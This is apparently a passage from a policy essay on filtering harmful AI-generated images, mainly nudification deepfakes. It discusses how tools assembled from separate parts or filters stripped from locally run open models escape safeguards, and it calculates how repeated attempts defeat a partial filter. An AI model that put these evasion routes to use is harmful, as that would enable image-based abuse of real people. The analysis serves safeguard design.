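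AI Forensics avoided part of this problem by using a photograph of a person who doesn't exist. An August update to the web page for its *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically finds Spaces able to make such images. Hugging Face could run a similar tool across its whole site. But a test with an invented child could still produce illegal material, so investigators can't simply extend the method to the most serious category.

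It is also unclear who must provide the safeguards when a user assembles a tool from parts. A user could combine a general model that fills in selected areas of a picture with a small add-on trained on photographs of one woman, even if neither part was designed for nudification. And if a developer publishes an open model with a filter attached, anyone who runs it on their own computer can remove the filter.

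The ban does not cover most other harmful pictures. As Bouchaud and Semenzin describe it, it does not apply to a realistic picture of a clothed colleague scrubbing a toilet while others laugh, or of a candidate at a party with Epstein.

### Harm from one picture and harm from many

The value of a partial filter depends on how harm increases with the number of pictures. If a generator draws nearly every criminal as a member of one ethnic group, the harm comes mainly from repetition, so a filter that stops 90% of those pictures should remove most of the harm. The same is roughly true of gore that people come across by accident, since each picture upsets only those who see it.

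When intimate images depict a real person, the first picture can cause most of the harm. Ornelas describes a journalist in Rio de Janeiro who, after people targeted her with fake nudes, wondered every time she entered a lift full of men whether they had seen the pictures. A filter that reduced the number of fakes from 20 to 2 would have helped her little. HealthDay's *Sexually Explicit Deepfakes Of Average Citizens Becoming More Common, Study Says* (2026) reports a survey in which about 7% of adults had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse, and 87% of those said it had affected their health, relationships, career or finances.

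That doesn't make partial filtering useless for intimate images, because the pictures have different victims. Suppose 1,000 people each want one fake nude of a different colleague, and a filter lets through 5% of attempts at random. If everybody gives up after one refusal, 50 colleagues become victims instead of 1,000. If everybody tries up to 20 times, the number is

1,000 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 642

The same filter prevents 95% of the harm in one case and 36% in the other, before counting anyone who goes to another service. Limiting repeated attempts, for example by suspending accounts, could therefore prevent more harm than making the filter slightly more accurate.

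False news doesn't clearly belong to either group. Most fakes probably attract little attention, so blocking a random half of them would usually prevent about half the harm. But a few, such as the pictures linking politicians to Epstein, reach millions of people, and a filter that blocked a thousand obscure fakes but missed those few would prevent very little harm.

Partial filtering is weakest when one person who gets past the filter can share the result with everyone it refused, as with an accurate diagram for making a toxin. Discouraging casual users does little to prevent this, so a developer has reason to accept many more false alarms for such diagrams than for pictures of stage daggers.
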